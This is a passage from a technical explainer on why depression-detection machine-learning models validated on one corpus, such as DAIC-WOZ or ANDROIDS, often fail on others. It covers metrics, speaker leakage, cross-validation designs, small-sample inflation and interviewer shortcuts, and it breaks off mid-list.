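# Why clinical machine-learning models validated on one dataset often fail on others: testing behavioural health AI across datasets

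## The datasets, the labels and the scores

Behavioural health AI estimates something about a person's mental state, such as whether they are depressed or how their psychosis will develop, from speech, facial movement, text, phone sensor logs or clinical records. Most of it is built with supervised machine learning. Researchers collect data from people whose condition they already know, train a model until its outputs fit the known answers, and then test it on people whose data wasn't used in training. The model often does well on people from the same dataset, but much worse on people recruited and recorded by another team. A clinic has its own patients, microphones and questionnaires, so the model's performance there will probably be closer to its performance on another team's data.

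Much of the public evidence concerns depression and recorded interviews. It comes from datasets called corpora. Each corpus holds recordings, texts, sensor logs or records that a team collected under one protocol, with a clinical label for every person.

### From an interview to a prediction

DAIC-WOZ is an American corpus of 189 interviews from the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California (USC ICT). According to USC ICT's manual, *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, the participant wears a headset microphone and talks to Ellie, an animated interviewer that a person in another room controls (WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz"). *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, by Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), counts 191 prompts that Ellie can use. They range from questions about sleep and lifestyle to requests to say more. A session lasts 16 minutes on average, according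 to USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* page.

Software then converts the recording into features, the numbers a model takes as input. It measures pitch, voice quality and the resonances of the vocal tract every 10 milliseconds, which produces about 96,000 rows for an average session. It also tracks 68 points on the face, the direction of gaze, the position of the head and a standard set of facial muscle movements. The transcript supplies the words. Researchers usually compress all this before training. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) reduced each person's facial data to 882 summary statistics, such as the mean and range of each movement. That is still three times the number of people in E-DAIC, the extended version of the corpus, and with so many statistics, some will match the labels by chance.

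The label comes from a labelling instrument, which may be a questionnaire, a rating scale or a diagnostic interview, and not from the recording. DAIC-WOZ uses the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions about symptoms. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and anyone with 10 or more counts as depressed.

Suppose a participant scores 11 and the model outputs a probability of 0.42. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the prediction is "not depressed", which is wrong. If the same person had ticked slightly milder answers and scored 9, the same output from the same recording would have counted as correct.

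### The corpora that recur

Six corpora turn up again and again in tests of depression models.

| Corpus | People (depressed) | Language | Interviewer and task | Recording | Labelling instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 (about 30%) | English | Ellie, under human control | Headset microphone, 16 kHz; face tracking | PHQ-8, cutoff 10 |
| E-DAIC | 275 (66 or 86) | English | Ellie, partly under human control, partly automatic | Audio; face tracking | PHQ-8, cutoff 10 |
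| CMDC | 78 (26) | Chinese | Semi-structured interview with 12 set questions | Audio; video for 45 people | PHQ-9 |
| MODMA (speech part) | 52 (23) | Chinese | 18 set questions, reading aloud, describing pictures | Studio microphone in a soundproof room, 44.1 kHz | Psychiatric diagnosis with the MINI interview |
| PDCH | 62 (depends on cutoff) | Chinese | Clinical consultation | Speech and transcript | HAMD-17, cutoff 8, 17 or 24 |
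| ANDROIDS | 118 (64) | Italian | Near-silent human interviewer; reading aloud | Laptop microphone in mental health centres | Psychiatrist's DSM-5 diagnosis |

DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC share sessions. E-DAIC includes the human-controlled sessions from DAIC-WOZ and adds others in which Ellie runs by itself, according to the manual, USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*. A model that works on both has therefore been tested less thoroughly than one that works on two independent datasets. The 30% figure for DAIC-WOZ comes from *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025). Published counts of depressed people in E-DAIC differ because the distributed yes-or-no labels do not always match the questionnaire scores.

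CMDC's official page, Zou's *Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus*, lists 78 people with audio, of whom 45 also have video. *Uncertainty aware domain incremental learning for cross domain depression detection* gives the split as 26 depressed and 52 healthy. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) notes that CMDC's PHQ-9 differs from the American PHQ-8 only in adding a ninth question, about suicidal thoughts.

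The remaining corpora are labelled from clinicians' judgements, but the kinds of judgement and patient differ. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), who introduced MODMA in *A multi-modal open dataset for mental-disorder analysis*, accepted patients with major depression who had taken no psychotropic drugs for two weeks. Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023), in *The Androids Corpus*, recorded people during treatment, and their depressed group includes 15 patients with bipolar disorder. Cai's team wanted to record in a quiet room with the microphone a fixed 20 centimetres from the mouth, while Tao's team wanted the conditions in which doctors and patients actually meet.

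PDCH uses the HAMD-17, the 17-item Hamilton depression scale, which a clinician fills in. The scale has no single agreed cutoff for depression, so *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) scored the corpus at three cutoffs.

### Reading the scores

Ishikawa and Duke's audit also provides real counts. They gave the transcript of each E-DAIC interview to gpt-oss-120b, a large language model that had not been trained on the corpus, and asked it to estimate the probability of depression. To turn each probability into a yes or no, they chose a cutoff using only the other participants' data. The cutoff was close to 0.15 every time.

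| | Model answers "depressed" | Model answers "not depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed (86 people) | 58 | 28 |
| Not depressed (189 people) | 51 | 138 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the model correctly identifies, here 58/86 = 0.67. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly labels "not depressed", here 138/189 = 0.73. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Plain accuracy is 0.71, but a model that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score 0.69 on this corpus without identifying any of the depressed people.

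The F1 score of a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the people the model correctly puts in the class, FP those it wrongly puts there and FN those it wrongly leaves out. This gives 116/195 = 0.595 for the depressed class and 276/355 = 0.777 for the healthy class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.686. A different cutoff on the same probabilities produces a different table and a different score.

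AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every ill person ranks above every healthy one. AUROC can't be calculated from the table because it requires the model's predicted probabilities. Here it was 0.825, so the model correctly ordered about 13,400 of the 16,254 possible pairs of one depressed and one healthy participant.

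A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the people given a probability of 0.3 are depressed. The language model here is probably not calibrated. If it were, people at the 0.15 cutoff would be depressed about half as often as participants overall (31% by these counts), which would be an oddly low threshold for classifying someone as depressed. More likely, its probabilities are too low, which doesn't change how they rank participants.

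### Testing at home and away

Internal validation means testing a model on held-out data from the same corpus it was trained on. E-DAIC's official split, for instance, assigns 163 people to training, 56 to development and 56 to the final test. With small corpora, researchers more often use k-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the corpus into k parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. ANDROIDS comes already divided into five such parts.

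External validation means testing on people from a different corpus, site, trial or period. In a cross-corpus test, the model is trained on one corpus and tested on people from another. The strictest version uses a frozen model, with its preprocessing, weights and decision threshold unchanged. Papers often call this zero-shot transfer.

A good internal result supports only the claim that the model works for more people who met the same interviewer, wore the same microphone and filled in the same form. Even within one dataset, training and test conditions may differ. E-DAIC's training set mixes human-controlled and automatic sessions, but its test set has only automatic ones.

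The following notation helps separate the ways a new corpus can differ from the training corpus. Let x be a person's features and y the label, 1 for depressed and 0 for not. P(x) is the distribution of features in a corpus, P(y) is the share of people with each label, and P(y | x) is the chance of each label given the features. A model that outputs probabilities is an estimate of P(y | x) made from the training corpus.

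In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. ANDROIDS has about two and a half women for every man, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues count 169 men and 105 women in E-DAIC. Women's voices are higher on average, so the distribution of pitch differs between the two corpora even if pitch relates to depression in the same way in both. If a model is trained on one corpus and tested on the other, most of the test voices belong to the sex with fewer training examples.

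In prevalence shift, P(y) changes. More than half of the people in ANDROIDS are depressed, against less than a third in E-DAIC, and the share is lower still in ordinary screening. In the counts above, 58 of the 109 people whom the language model flagged were depressed, or 53%. Ishikawa and Duke cite a World Health Organization estimate that 5.7% of adults have depression. Among 1,000 such adults, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag about 254, so only 13% of the people it flagged would be depressed. P(y | x) changes too, since by Bayes' rule it equals P(x | y)P(y)/P(x). But depressed people, though a smaller share of the population, still talk as they did before and still get the same label.

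Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input gets a different label. For example, a PDCH patient with a Hamilton score of 20 is a case if the cutoff is 17 but not if it is 24, even though the recording is identical. Better audio or a better model cannot determine which label is right.

Real corpora usually differ in several ways at once. E-DAIC and ANDROIDS differ in sex ratio, the share of ill people, the meaning of the label, language and microphone. If a model scores lower on ANDROIDS than on E-DAIC, the cause cannot be identified from the lower score alone.

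A low balanced accuracy or macro-F1 may not show whether a model can still distinguish depressed people from healthy ones. Suppose a frozen model is tested on ten new people, seven of them depressed. It gives the depressed people probabilities between 0.30 and 0.45 and the healthy people probabilities between 0.05 and 0.20. Every depressed person ranks above every healthy one, so AUROC is 1. But all ten probabilities fall below the 0.5 cutoff, so the model classifies everyone as healthy and misses all seven depressed people. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 and macro-F1 is 0.23.

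Something similar, though less clear-cut, seems to have happened when Ishikawa and Duke took a text model built on CMDC and tested it unchanged on 36 people from MODMA. Its AUROC fell from about 0.98 on CMDC to 0.672 on MODMA, which is modest and, with so few people, uncertain. Its macro-F1 on MODMA was 0.265. A model that puts all 36 people in one class and is right about 13 of them has an F1 of 26/49 for that class and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.265. So the model most likely gave everyone the same answer and got 23 of the 36 wrong, while its probabilities still held some information about who was ill. A new cutoff might recover part of that information, but it could not do much for a model whose AUROC had dropped to 0.5.

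### Why there are so few corpora

All of this requires several corpora. Tao and colleagues made theirs partly because nobody can use a single corpus to test whether a method still works when the setting, sensors, people or language change. The obstacles to making a corpus are mostly not technical, as Cai and colleagues' account of MODMA shows. Psychiatrists had to diagnose the patients, because the team considered self-rating scales less thorough. The team had to record the patients before they started medication. Participants also had to sit through experiments that can last hours, although lack of motivation is one of the symptoms of the illness.

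Privacy limits what a team can share. A recorded interview about someone's mental health contains their face, their voice and often the names of places they know. The makers of DAIC-WOZ silence identifying remarks in the audio. *Depression Diagnosis and Analysis via Multimodal Multi-order Factor Fusion* (2023) notes that E-DAIC provides extracted features instead of video, and that CMDC provides them instead of both audio and video. This protects participants, but a team whose model needs raw video cannot validate it on either corpus.

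The participants' consent also limits USC ICT to sharing its interviews with academics and other non-profit researchers. The download page for the *Androids Depression Corpus* (ANDROIDS), by Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, restricts the data to non-commercial academic research and forbids passing it on. CMDC requires a signed licence and a passcode. A company selling a depression detector therefore cannot use some of the data on which outsiders would most like to see it tested.

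Researchers therefore reuse the datasets they can get. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that DAIC-WOZ was the most common speech dataset and that 68% of the studies it covered used English data. Researchers who study brain recordings also reuse datasets. *Beyond the label "major depressive disorder"* (2025), a review of electroencephalography studies, found 32 that relied entirely on public data. Those studies used seven datasets between them, most often MODMA, whose main brain-recording set has 24 patients.

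## Splitting and scoring within one dataset

A few hundred people is not many to train a model on, so researchers often cut each recording into short segments and give every segment its speaker's label. DAIC-WOZ's 189 interviews then become several thousand examples. The choice of which segments to train on and which to test on can alone change the reported accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

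### Shuffling the segments

The easiest way to split a dataset is to shuffle all the segments and set some aside at random for testing, but most people then have segments in both the training set and the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, call this record-wise splitting. They illustrate the problem with two imaginary healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model would be right about half the time on a new person. If each person supplies ten records and the researchers shuffle them, however, nearly every test record has the same speed and label as a training record from the same person, and a model that only matches speeds scores 100%.

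Splitting a dataset's segments at random can put segments from the same person in both the training and test sets. This causes leakage, which means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. The test score then measures how well the model labels another few seconds of someone whose label was in the training data. A clinic that wants to screen new patients needs to know how well the model labels people who were not in the training data.

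Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of speaker overlap in DAIC-WOZ. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments of five utterances each and randomly chose 38 of the 189 participants as test speakers. Half of each test speaker's segments, 714 in total, formed the test set. The first training set held 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second, the team replaced 714 of those segments with the 714 unused segments from the test speakers. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, and only the overlap in speakers changed.

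The table gives the results for models that the team fine-tuned, meaning it trained a general speech model further on the interviews. The adversarial versions add a penalty for features that reveal who is speaking. The last column shows how accurately the team could identify the speaker when the training and test sets shared speakers. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, overlapping speakers | Speaker identification |
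|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, last layer | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Same, adversarial | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, all layers | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| Same, adversarial | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
| XLS-R plus hand-made features | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |
| Same, adversarial | 54.76% | 54.76% | 10.36% |

The 58.74% accuracy should be compared with what a constant answer would score on the same test segments. About 70% of DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, and a constant answer would beat the model if that were the baseline, but these accuracies count segments, and the 38 test speakers have their own balance of labels. The bottom row of the table suggests what that balance is. Its accuracy is 54.76%, which is what a model would score if it gave all 714 segments the same answer and was right about 391 of them. Such a model would have an F1 of 0.7077 for the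 larger class, the same F1 that Yeh and colleagues report for this row. (They label the column macro-F1, but a constant answer would have a macro-F1 of only 0.354, so at least some of those scores cover one class.) The baseline is therefore probably 54.8%. The model that scored 97.65% under overlap beats it by four points on new speakers, and the best model in the table beats it by almost 16.

When the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, the models that reached 95% accuracy or more on depression were all good at telling speakers apart. The XLS-R models, which were bad at it, never exceeded 67%. But when the team left the pretrained part of Wav2Vec 2.0 unchanged, it could identify 96% of speakers and still reached only 77% accuracy on depression. A model apparently needs some fine-tuning before it can use a speaker's identity to predict the label. Adversarial training gave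 little protection, raising accuracy on new speakers in three of the study's six comparisons and lowering it in the other three.

DAIC-WOZ has one interview per person, so the two halves of a test speaker's data also share a room, a headset position and a mood, and a model could match any of these. The study used a single draw of 38 test speakers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The gap also appears with datasets other than DAIC-WOZ and with other models. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, trained a simple classifier on features from another speech model, WavLM, using three-second segments. When they let the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, F1 for the depressed class rose from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA. MODMA's recording conditions were uniform, so differences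 between rooms can't explain much of the rise there. A milder form of leakage, in which the test data help to set the scale of the features, changed the scores by less than 0.001.

Leakage can also make the model itself worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, trained models to predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ utterances. They held out a fifth of the participants and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, once splitting by person and once by utterance. They stopped training when the validation error stopped falling. For audio, splitting by utterance cut the average validation error from 4.98 to 3.60 points but raised the error on the held-out participants from 5.00 to 5.37. Predicting the training group's average score for everyone gives an error of 5.15. Memorising speakers probably kept lowering the validation error,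 so training continued after the model had stopped learning anything useful about new people. For text, the validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference that could be chance. A smaller drop would make sense if a few sentences identify a person less reliably than a voice does.

Estimates of how often this happens vary with the literature and with how strict the auditor is. Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers predicting clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors split their data by record. Those papers reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for papers that split by person, and the two groups received similar numbers of citations. Among 66 DAIC-WOZ studies, Danylenko and Unold confirmed leakage in six and could not rule it out in another 16, because the papers did not describe the split well enough.

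Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, audited the 25 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis of speech and deep learning, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. They judged that 12 had data leakage or were at high risk of it. Three of these judgements rest on weak evidence. Two are based only on training and validation curves that look too similar, and one on the paper being about speaker identity. The average accuracy of the 12 studies is 0.82, against 0.80 for the other 13. If the three doubtful cases are moved to the other group, the averages become 0.85 for the remaining nine and 0.78 for the other 16. Leakage may therefore have inflated this literature, but it can't be the only reason for the high scores, since some studies with no sign of it score just as high.

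### The dispute over splitting by person

The obvious remedy is a subject-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. When Saeb's team urged researchers to use it for diagnosis, a reviewer of their paper, Max Little, disagreed. The journal published the exchange as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*.

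Little's argument rests on the assumption in cross-validation theory that training and test data come from the same distribution. A random split of records satisfies this assumption. But people differ, so their records form clusters, and holding out a whole person gives the test data a different distribution from the training data. Little showed this for a feature in a Parkinson's voice dataset, where every person's values differed detectably from everyone else's. A model may do badly on a held-out cluster simply because part of the pattern was missing from its training data. On this view, the lower score under a subject-disjoint split may partly be an artefact of the split. Little also argued that if a model relies on identity, researchers should find and remove that confound, because changing the split leaves it in place.

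Saeb's team replied that a clinic's next patient is exactly such a missing cluster. With record-wise splitting, they wrote, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their original paper has a simulation that bears on this. Each simulated measurement is

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a quirk that stays with the person, v varies from record to record and ε is background noise common to the population. The letters a to d set the size of each part. With few people, making the personal quirks larger drove up the error under a subject-disjoint split and left the record-wise error almost unchanged, because the training set already contained everybody's quirks. Saeb and colleagues then generated ten new people to find the true error. The subject-disjoint estimate was close to it and the record-wise estimate was far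 too low. The gap shrank as the number of people grew, since it is harder to recognise one person among many.

Splitting by person therefore seems right for testing a model that will diagnose new patients. The clustering Little describes is real, but it also makes the clinical task hard, so a test that avoids it measures an easier task. Little's other warnings are more convincing. If people differ a lot and the dataset has few of them, a subject-disjoint score can vary widely depending on who is in the test set. Splitting by person also doesn't control for confounds other than identity.

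### When the patient comes back

When a model is meant to make predictions about a patient over time, it can legitimately use that patient's earlier data. For example, a patient in treatment might carry a phone that logs sleep and movement, fill in the PHQ-9 every two weeks, and want early warning of a relapse. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in the 2017 exchange, argued that the intended use should decide the split, and that for prognosis from continuous measurements, researchers should hold out future measurements and keep the same person in both the training and test sets.

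A random split is still wrong here because it would train the model on week 10 and test it on week 9, whereas a clinic can't use future questionnaires to make a prediction. The split has to follow the calendar, for example by training on the first eight weeks and testing on the next four. The model also needs to be compared with a tougher baseline than the majority class. Depression often changes slowly, so repeating the patient's last known score may already be quite accurate, and a model that can't beat this baseline has only learned to identify the patient.

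In Yeh and colleagues' overlapping condition, both halves of the data come from the same interview and have the same label, so the model never has to detect whether someone has got better or worse. The condition therefore can't really simulate repeated diagnosis, although they describe it that way.

Published sensing studies use all of these methods, sometimes without making clear which, so an accuracy of 90% would mean different things in different studies. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review, describes two studies that pooled days from all participants and split them at random, one that left out whole participants, and one that built a separate model for each woman. Another study used k-fold cross-validation but didn't report whether it kept each participant's data in a single fold.

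### Folds that keep people apart

In subject-disjoint k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide people into k parts, usually with a similar share of depressed people in each, before cutting the recordings into segments. Every step that learns from data, including feature scaling, uses only data from the people in the training set. The score estimates how well a model trained on most of the corpus would do on other people from the same source.

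The score still depends on which people end up in the training set and which in the test set. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and in most of these studies it determines both this split and the model's starting weights. Sha and colleagues found that only one of the 25 studies they examined had used several seeds, and Danylenko and Unold found that 54 of 66 reported a single run. A good result from a single run may be due to luck, or to researchers trying seeds until one worked well.

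Sha's team used a deliberately simple model to show how much the split can change a score. They took recordings of people reading the same passage aloud, split each recording in half, and averaged 60 measurements of the sound spectrum over each half. To classify a second half, the model found the five most similar first halves in its training data and took a majority vote. When the training data included the test speakers' own first halves, each speaker could supply one of the five votes. This raised balanced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, averaged over 50 seeds. Plain accuracy for individual seeds ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. A nearest-neighbour model has no random starting weights, so this whole range comes from how each seed divided people between the sets.

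Sha's team then tested whether any signal remains when no person appears in both the training and test data and results are averaged over many random seeds. They used Bridge2AI, a voice dataset of 833 people from five specialist clinics in North America, and counted a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression. None of eleven acoustic features had a correlation with depression stronger than 0.08. Logistic regression on those features reached a balanced accuracy of 0.54, and two other standard classifiers reached about 0.51. A small recurrent neural network, given the spectrum over time, reached 0.50. When the team tested for loneliness, the network fit its training speakers almost perfectly but did slightly worse than chance on new ones. Sha and colleagues report no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio.

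That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The team had only measurements that the dataset's makers had already computed, not raw recordings, so it couldn't use speech models like those in Yeh's study. It also didn't tune any of its classifiers. The reported results come from reading aloud, which leaves little room for the pauses and word choices of an interview, although a story-recall task gave much the same results. The comparison group is unusual because people came to these clinics with voice and neurological disorders as well as mood disorders. Someone with damaged vocal cords may sound flat or hoarse without being depressed, which arguably makes the test more realistic but also harder than telling depressed volunteers from healthy ones. The table of participants also has a small error, since it gives a total of 773 but lists 100 depressed and 678 non-depressed people,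 which make 778. The counts need checking, though a difference of five people wouldn't change the result.

Another study supports the null result for simple voice measurements. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) averaged pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length over each DAIC-WOZ interview. The averages were very consistent between odd and even parts of an interview, so they measure something stable about the recording. None correlated with PHQ-8 scores beyond 0.044 in either direction, and the data were precise enough to rule out a correlation of 0.2. However, one fine-tuned model reached 70% on new speakers in DAIC-WOZ, and Pattanayak's team got an AUROC of 0.643 on E-DAIC without overlap, so audio may well carry a weak signal that averages of pitch and loudness miss.

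### Leaving out one person at a time

Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation is k-fold cross-validation with one person in each fold. With 275 people, researchers train 275 models, each on 274 people, and test each model on the person left out. This estimates how well a model trained on nearly the whole corpus would do on one more person from it. The folds don't depend on a random seed, and even small corpora lose almost no training data.

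Varoquaux advises against leave-one-out designs because a test set of one gives hardly any information about errors. Researchers also have to pool the predictions of all the models before they can compute an AUROC. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) analyses in detail a problem this pooling causes. A model that has learned nothing tends to predict the average of its training labels for everyone. With the count of 86 depressed people among E-DAIC's 275, that average is 85 of 274 (31.0%) when the person left out is depressed and 86 of 274 (31.4%) when the person left out is healthy. The model therefore ranks every depressed person just below every healthy one, and its pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

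The effect is smaller in real models. On random data, Austin and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.23 from logistic regression and 0.48 from random forests, which combine many decision trees. To correct for this, they drop one random person with the opposite label to the held-out person from each training set, which keeps the share of cases constant. In four published biomedical analyses, this raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.021. Without this correction, the design tends to make weak models look worse than they are, which is safer than making them look better.

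In Probe A of their audit, Ishikawa and Duke used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation to get a reference score for E-DAIC that doesn't depend on the official test set. A model trained on the transcripts reached a macro-F1 of 0.621, and the language model gpt-oss-120b reached 0.686 on its own. A network that combined the transcripts with the language model's probability reached 0.723, which to their knowledge is the best result reported with this design.

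The combination gives fewer false alarms than the language model alone (34 against 51), but it misses more of the 86 depressed people (32 against 28). Its AUROC is also lower, at 0.768 against 0.825. Part of that drop might come from the bias Austin's team describes, which can affect a model retrained for each person but not a language model's fixed scores. Training on 274 people raised macro-F1 by less than 0.04 over the general-purpose language model, which had not been trained on any of them.

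### Choosing features and settings

Researchers usually test several models, varying the features, settings and cutoffs, and keep the one that works best. If they choose it using the same people they use for the final score, that score is too high, even when no one appears in both the training and test sets.

Sadeghi's facial data, with 882 statistics per person, illustrate how this happens. Even if faces had nothing to do with depression, about 44 of the statistics would pass if a team tested each one against the labels at the usual 5% level. Those 44 would match the labels of these particular people by chance, including the people later placed in the test folds, so a model built on them would seem to predict depression in every fold.

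Nested cross-validation prevents this with two loops. The outer loop sets some people aside. The inner loop runs cross-validation on the rest to choose the features, settings and cutoff, and the resulting model is scored once on the people set aside. The process then repeats with another group set aside. Each round may make different choices, so the final score estimates how well the model-building procedure, including its automated choices, works on new people from the same corpus, not how well any single model does.

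Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation designs on pure noise, where the correct accuracy is 50%. When they developed the model on all the data and then ran ordinary k-fold cross-validation, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still somewhat too high with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a single untouched test set both gave about 50% at every sample size. Selecting features on the pooled data inflated accuracy considerably more than tuning the model's settings on the same data. A 2026 review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, found that studies still frequently selected features on the full dataset before splitting it.

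Nested cross-validation only covers choices that the computer makes. If a researcher sees a disappointing nested score, changes the model and reruns it, the people in the outer test folds have influenced the model. Saeb's team regard this as the main weakness of subject-disjoint cross-validation, and suggest isolating the test data from the start or running a preregistered replication.

### The official test set

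A fixed official test set is meant to provide that isolation. The makers of a corpus choose the test participants once, and everyone reports results on them. This measures how one finished model does on one group of people and lets readers compare papers directly. DAIC-WOZ has 107 people for training, 35 for validation and 47 for the test. But Danylenko and Unold found that only 20 of their 66 studies reported results on a held-out test set. The rest used the validation set, which teams often also use to pick their best model.

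Even when researchers follow the rules, a small test set is an unreliable way to identify the best model. In Probe B, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 models for E-DAIC by combining eight sets of inputs, two ways of summarising an interview and six learning methods. They ranked the models twice, once by five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and once by macro-F1 on the 56 people in it.

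The two rankings agreed only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The best model by cross-validation came twentieth on the official test, and the official test's winner came forty-first by cross-validation. The rankings shared no models in their top three and only one in their top five. Ishikawa and Duke also redrew the 56 test people at random 4,000 times, allowing repeats. The official test's winner came first in only 32% of the draws, and its plausible ranks ran from 1 to 19.

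Chance isn't the only reason for the disagreement, because the official test set has only automatic interviews. Ranks can also exaggerate the disagreement, since the scores of the 96 models are so close that a tiny change moves a model many places. But papers that claim to beat the state of the art on E-DAIC often rely on such tiny changes.

A worked example shows how little 56 people can establish. If the official test set has the same share of depressed people as the whole corpus, about 17 of the 56 are depressed. Suppose a model detects 13 of them. Its sensitivity is p = 13/17 = 76%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

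(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with n = 17 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 53% to 90%. At the bottom of that range the model misses almost half of all depressed people, and at the top it misses one in ten.

Suppose a rival model detects the same 13 people and two more. Its sensitivity is 88%, up 12 points, but the confidence interval runs from 66% to 97%. Since both models were tested on the same people, the fairest comparison looks only at the two people on whom they disagree. If the models were equally good, both disagreements would favour the rival a quarter of the time. Estimating a sensitivity of 76% to within five points either way would require a test set with about 280 depressed people, which is more than the 275 participants, depressed or not, in all of E-DAIC.

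### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Small studies report high accuracies more often than low ones, so small samples do more than add noise. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. Half of the studies had 80 participants or fewer. The correlation between the logarithm of sample size and reported accuracy was −0.70, so sample size alone accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. The 2026 ADHD review describes the same pattern in psychiatric brain imaging, where small studies report accuracies of up to 95% and large studies of the same question report 60 to 65%.

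Flawed validation partly explains why models fail on other datasets. Some studies put recordings of the same speaker in both the training and test sets, or select features using both sets together. Simulations by Saeb's and Vabalas's teams show that these flaws inflate scores most when a dataset has few people.

Selective publication would produce the same pattern even if every team split its data perfectly. If 20 teams each test a worthless model on 40 people, half of them ill, the luckiest team will get an accuracy of around 65% by chance. With 1,000 people per team, the luckiest would get about 53%. If only the best result is published in each case, only the small study will look promising. A similar thing happens when one team tries 20 models on the same few people and publishes the best. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review,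 puts the error of a cross-validated accuracy at around 10 percentage points either way for 100 people. It also warns that the spread between folds, which papers often report as their uncertainty, understates this error.

Small studies may also report higher accuracy without any error in method, because their task is easier. A small study often recruits at one site with strict criteria, which gives it clear cases, clearly healthy controls and one set of equipment. A large study has to include more sites and more borderline patients, so its lower accuracy may reflect a harder task. The correlation between sample size and accuracy isn't enough to separate these causes. Whichever matters most, a score of 90% from 60 people is likely to fall in a larger sample.

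### What no internal split can show

Splits within one dataset cannot test the effect of anything that all its data have in common, because the training and test data share it. This is true even if a team keeps each participant's data on one side of the split, makes its modelling choices in nested splits, averages over many random seeds and has enough participants for a narrow confidence interval.

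Little gives the example of a dataset in which all the healthy participants are younger than the patients. Age changes the voice, so a model can score well by estimating age. Every fold has the same imbalance, so the model can score well on all of them. Little worried that people would trust the result because the researchers had used the approved split. The same could happen if a team recorded its patients in a hospital and its controls in a university office, or if an interviewer who knew the diagnosis spoke more gently to the patients.

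With a corpus from several sites, researchers can run a stricter test by leaving out one whole site at a time, as Varoquaux and others did with brain scans to see whether a diagnostic pattern would carry over. Most depression corpora come from a single team, so researchers need another team's data to run this test, and few take that step. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a 2025 review of phone and wearable studies, found external validation in one study out of 42.

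Two of the strongest published pipelines, one built on CMDC and one on ANDROIDS, had passed the internal test. Neither used the same person's data for both training and testing, and Ishikawa and Duke reproduced F1 scores of about 0.95 for each. When Ishikawa and Duke ran the pipelines unchanged on other corpora, both did much worse.

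## Checking whether the model reads the patient or the interview

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one corpus for reasons unrelated to the illness. Splitting the data by person does not remove it, because every fold contains it, as with the age difference in Little's example. In a corpus of interviews, the interviewer's questions can be a shortcut.

### How the questions come to carry the label

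This happens in DAIC-WOZ. The person controlling Ellie chooses the next prompt partly from what the participant has just said, so Ellie's side of the transcript comes to depend on the label:

1. Ellie asks whether the participant has ever had a diagnosis of depression. Both depressed and healthy participants get this question, so it is a poor clue to the label.
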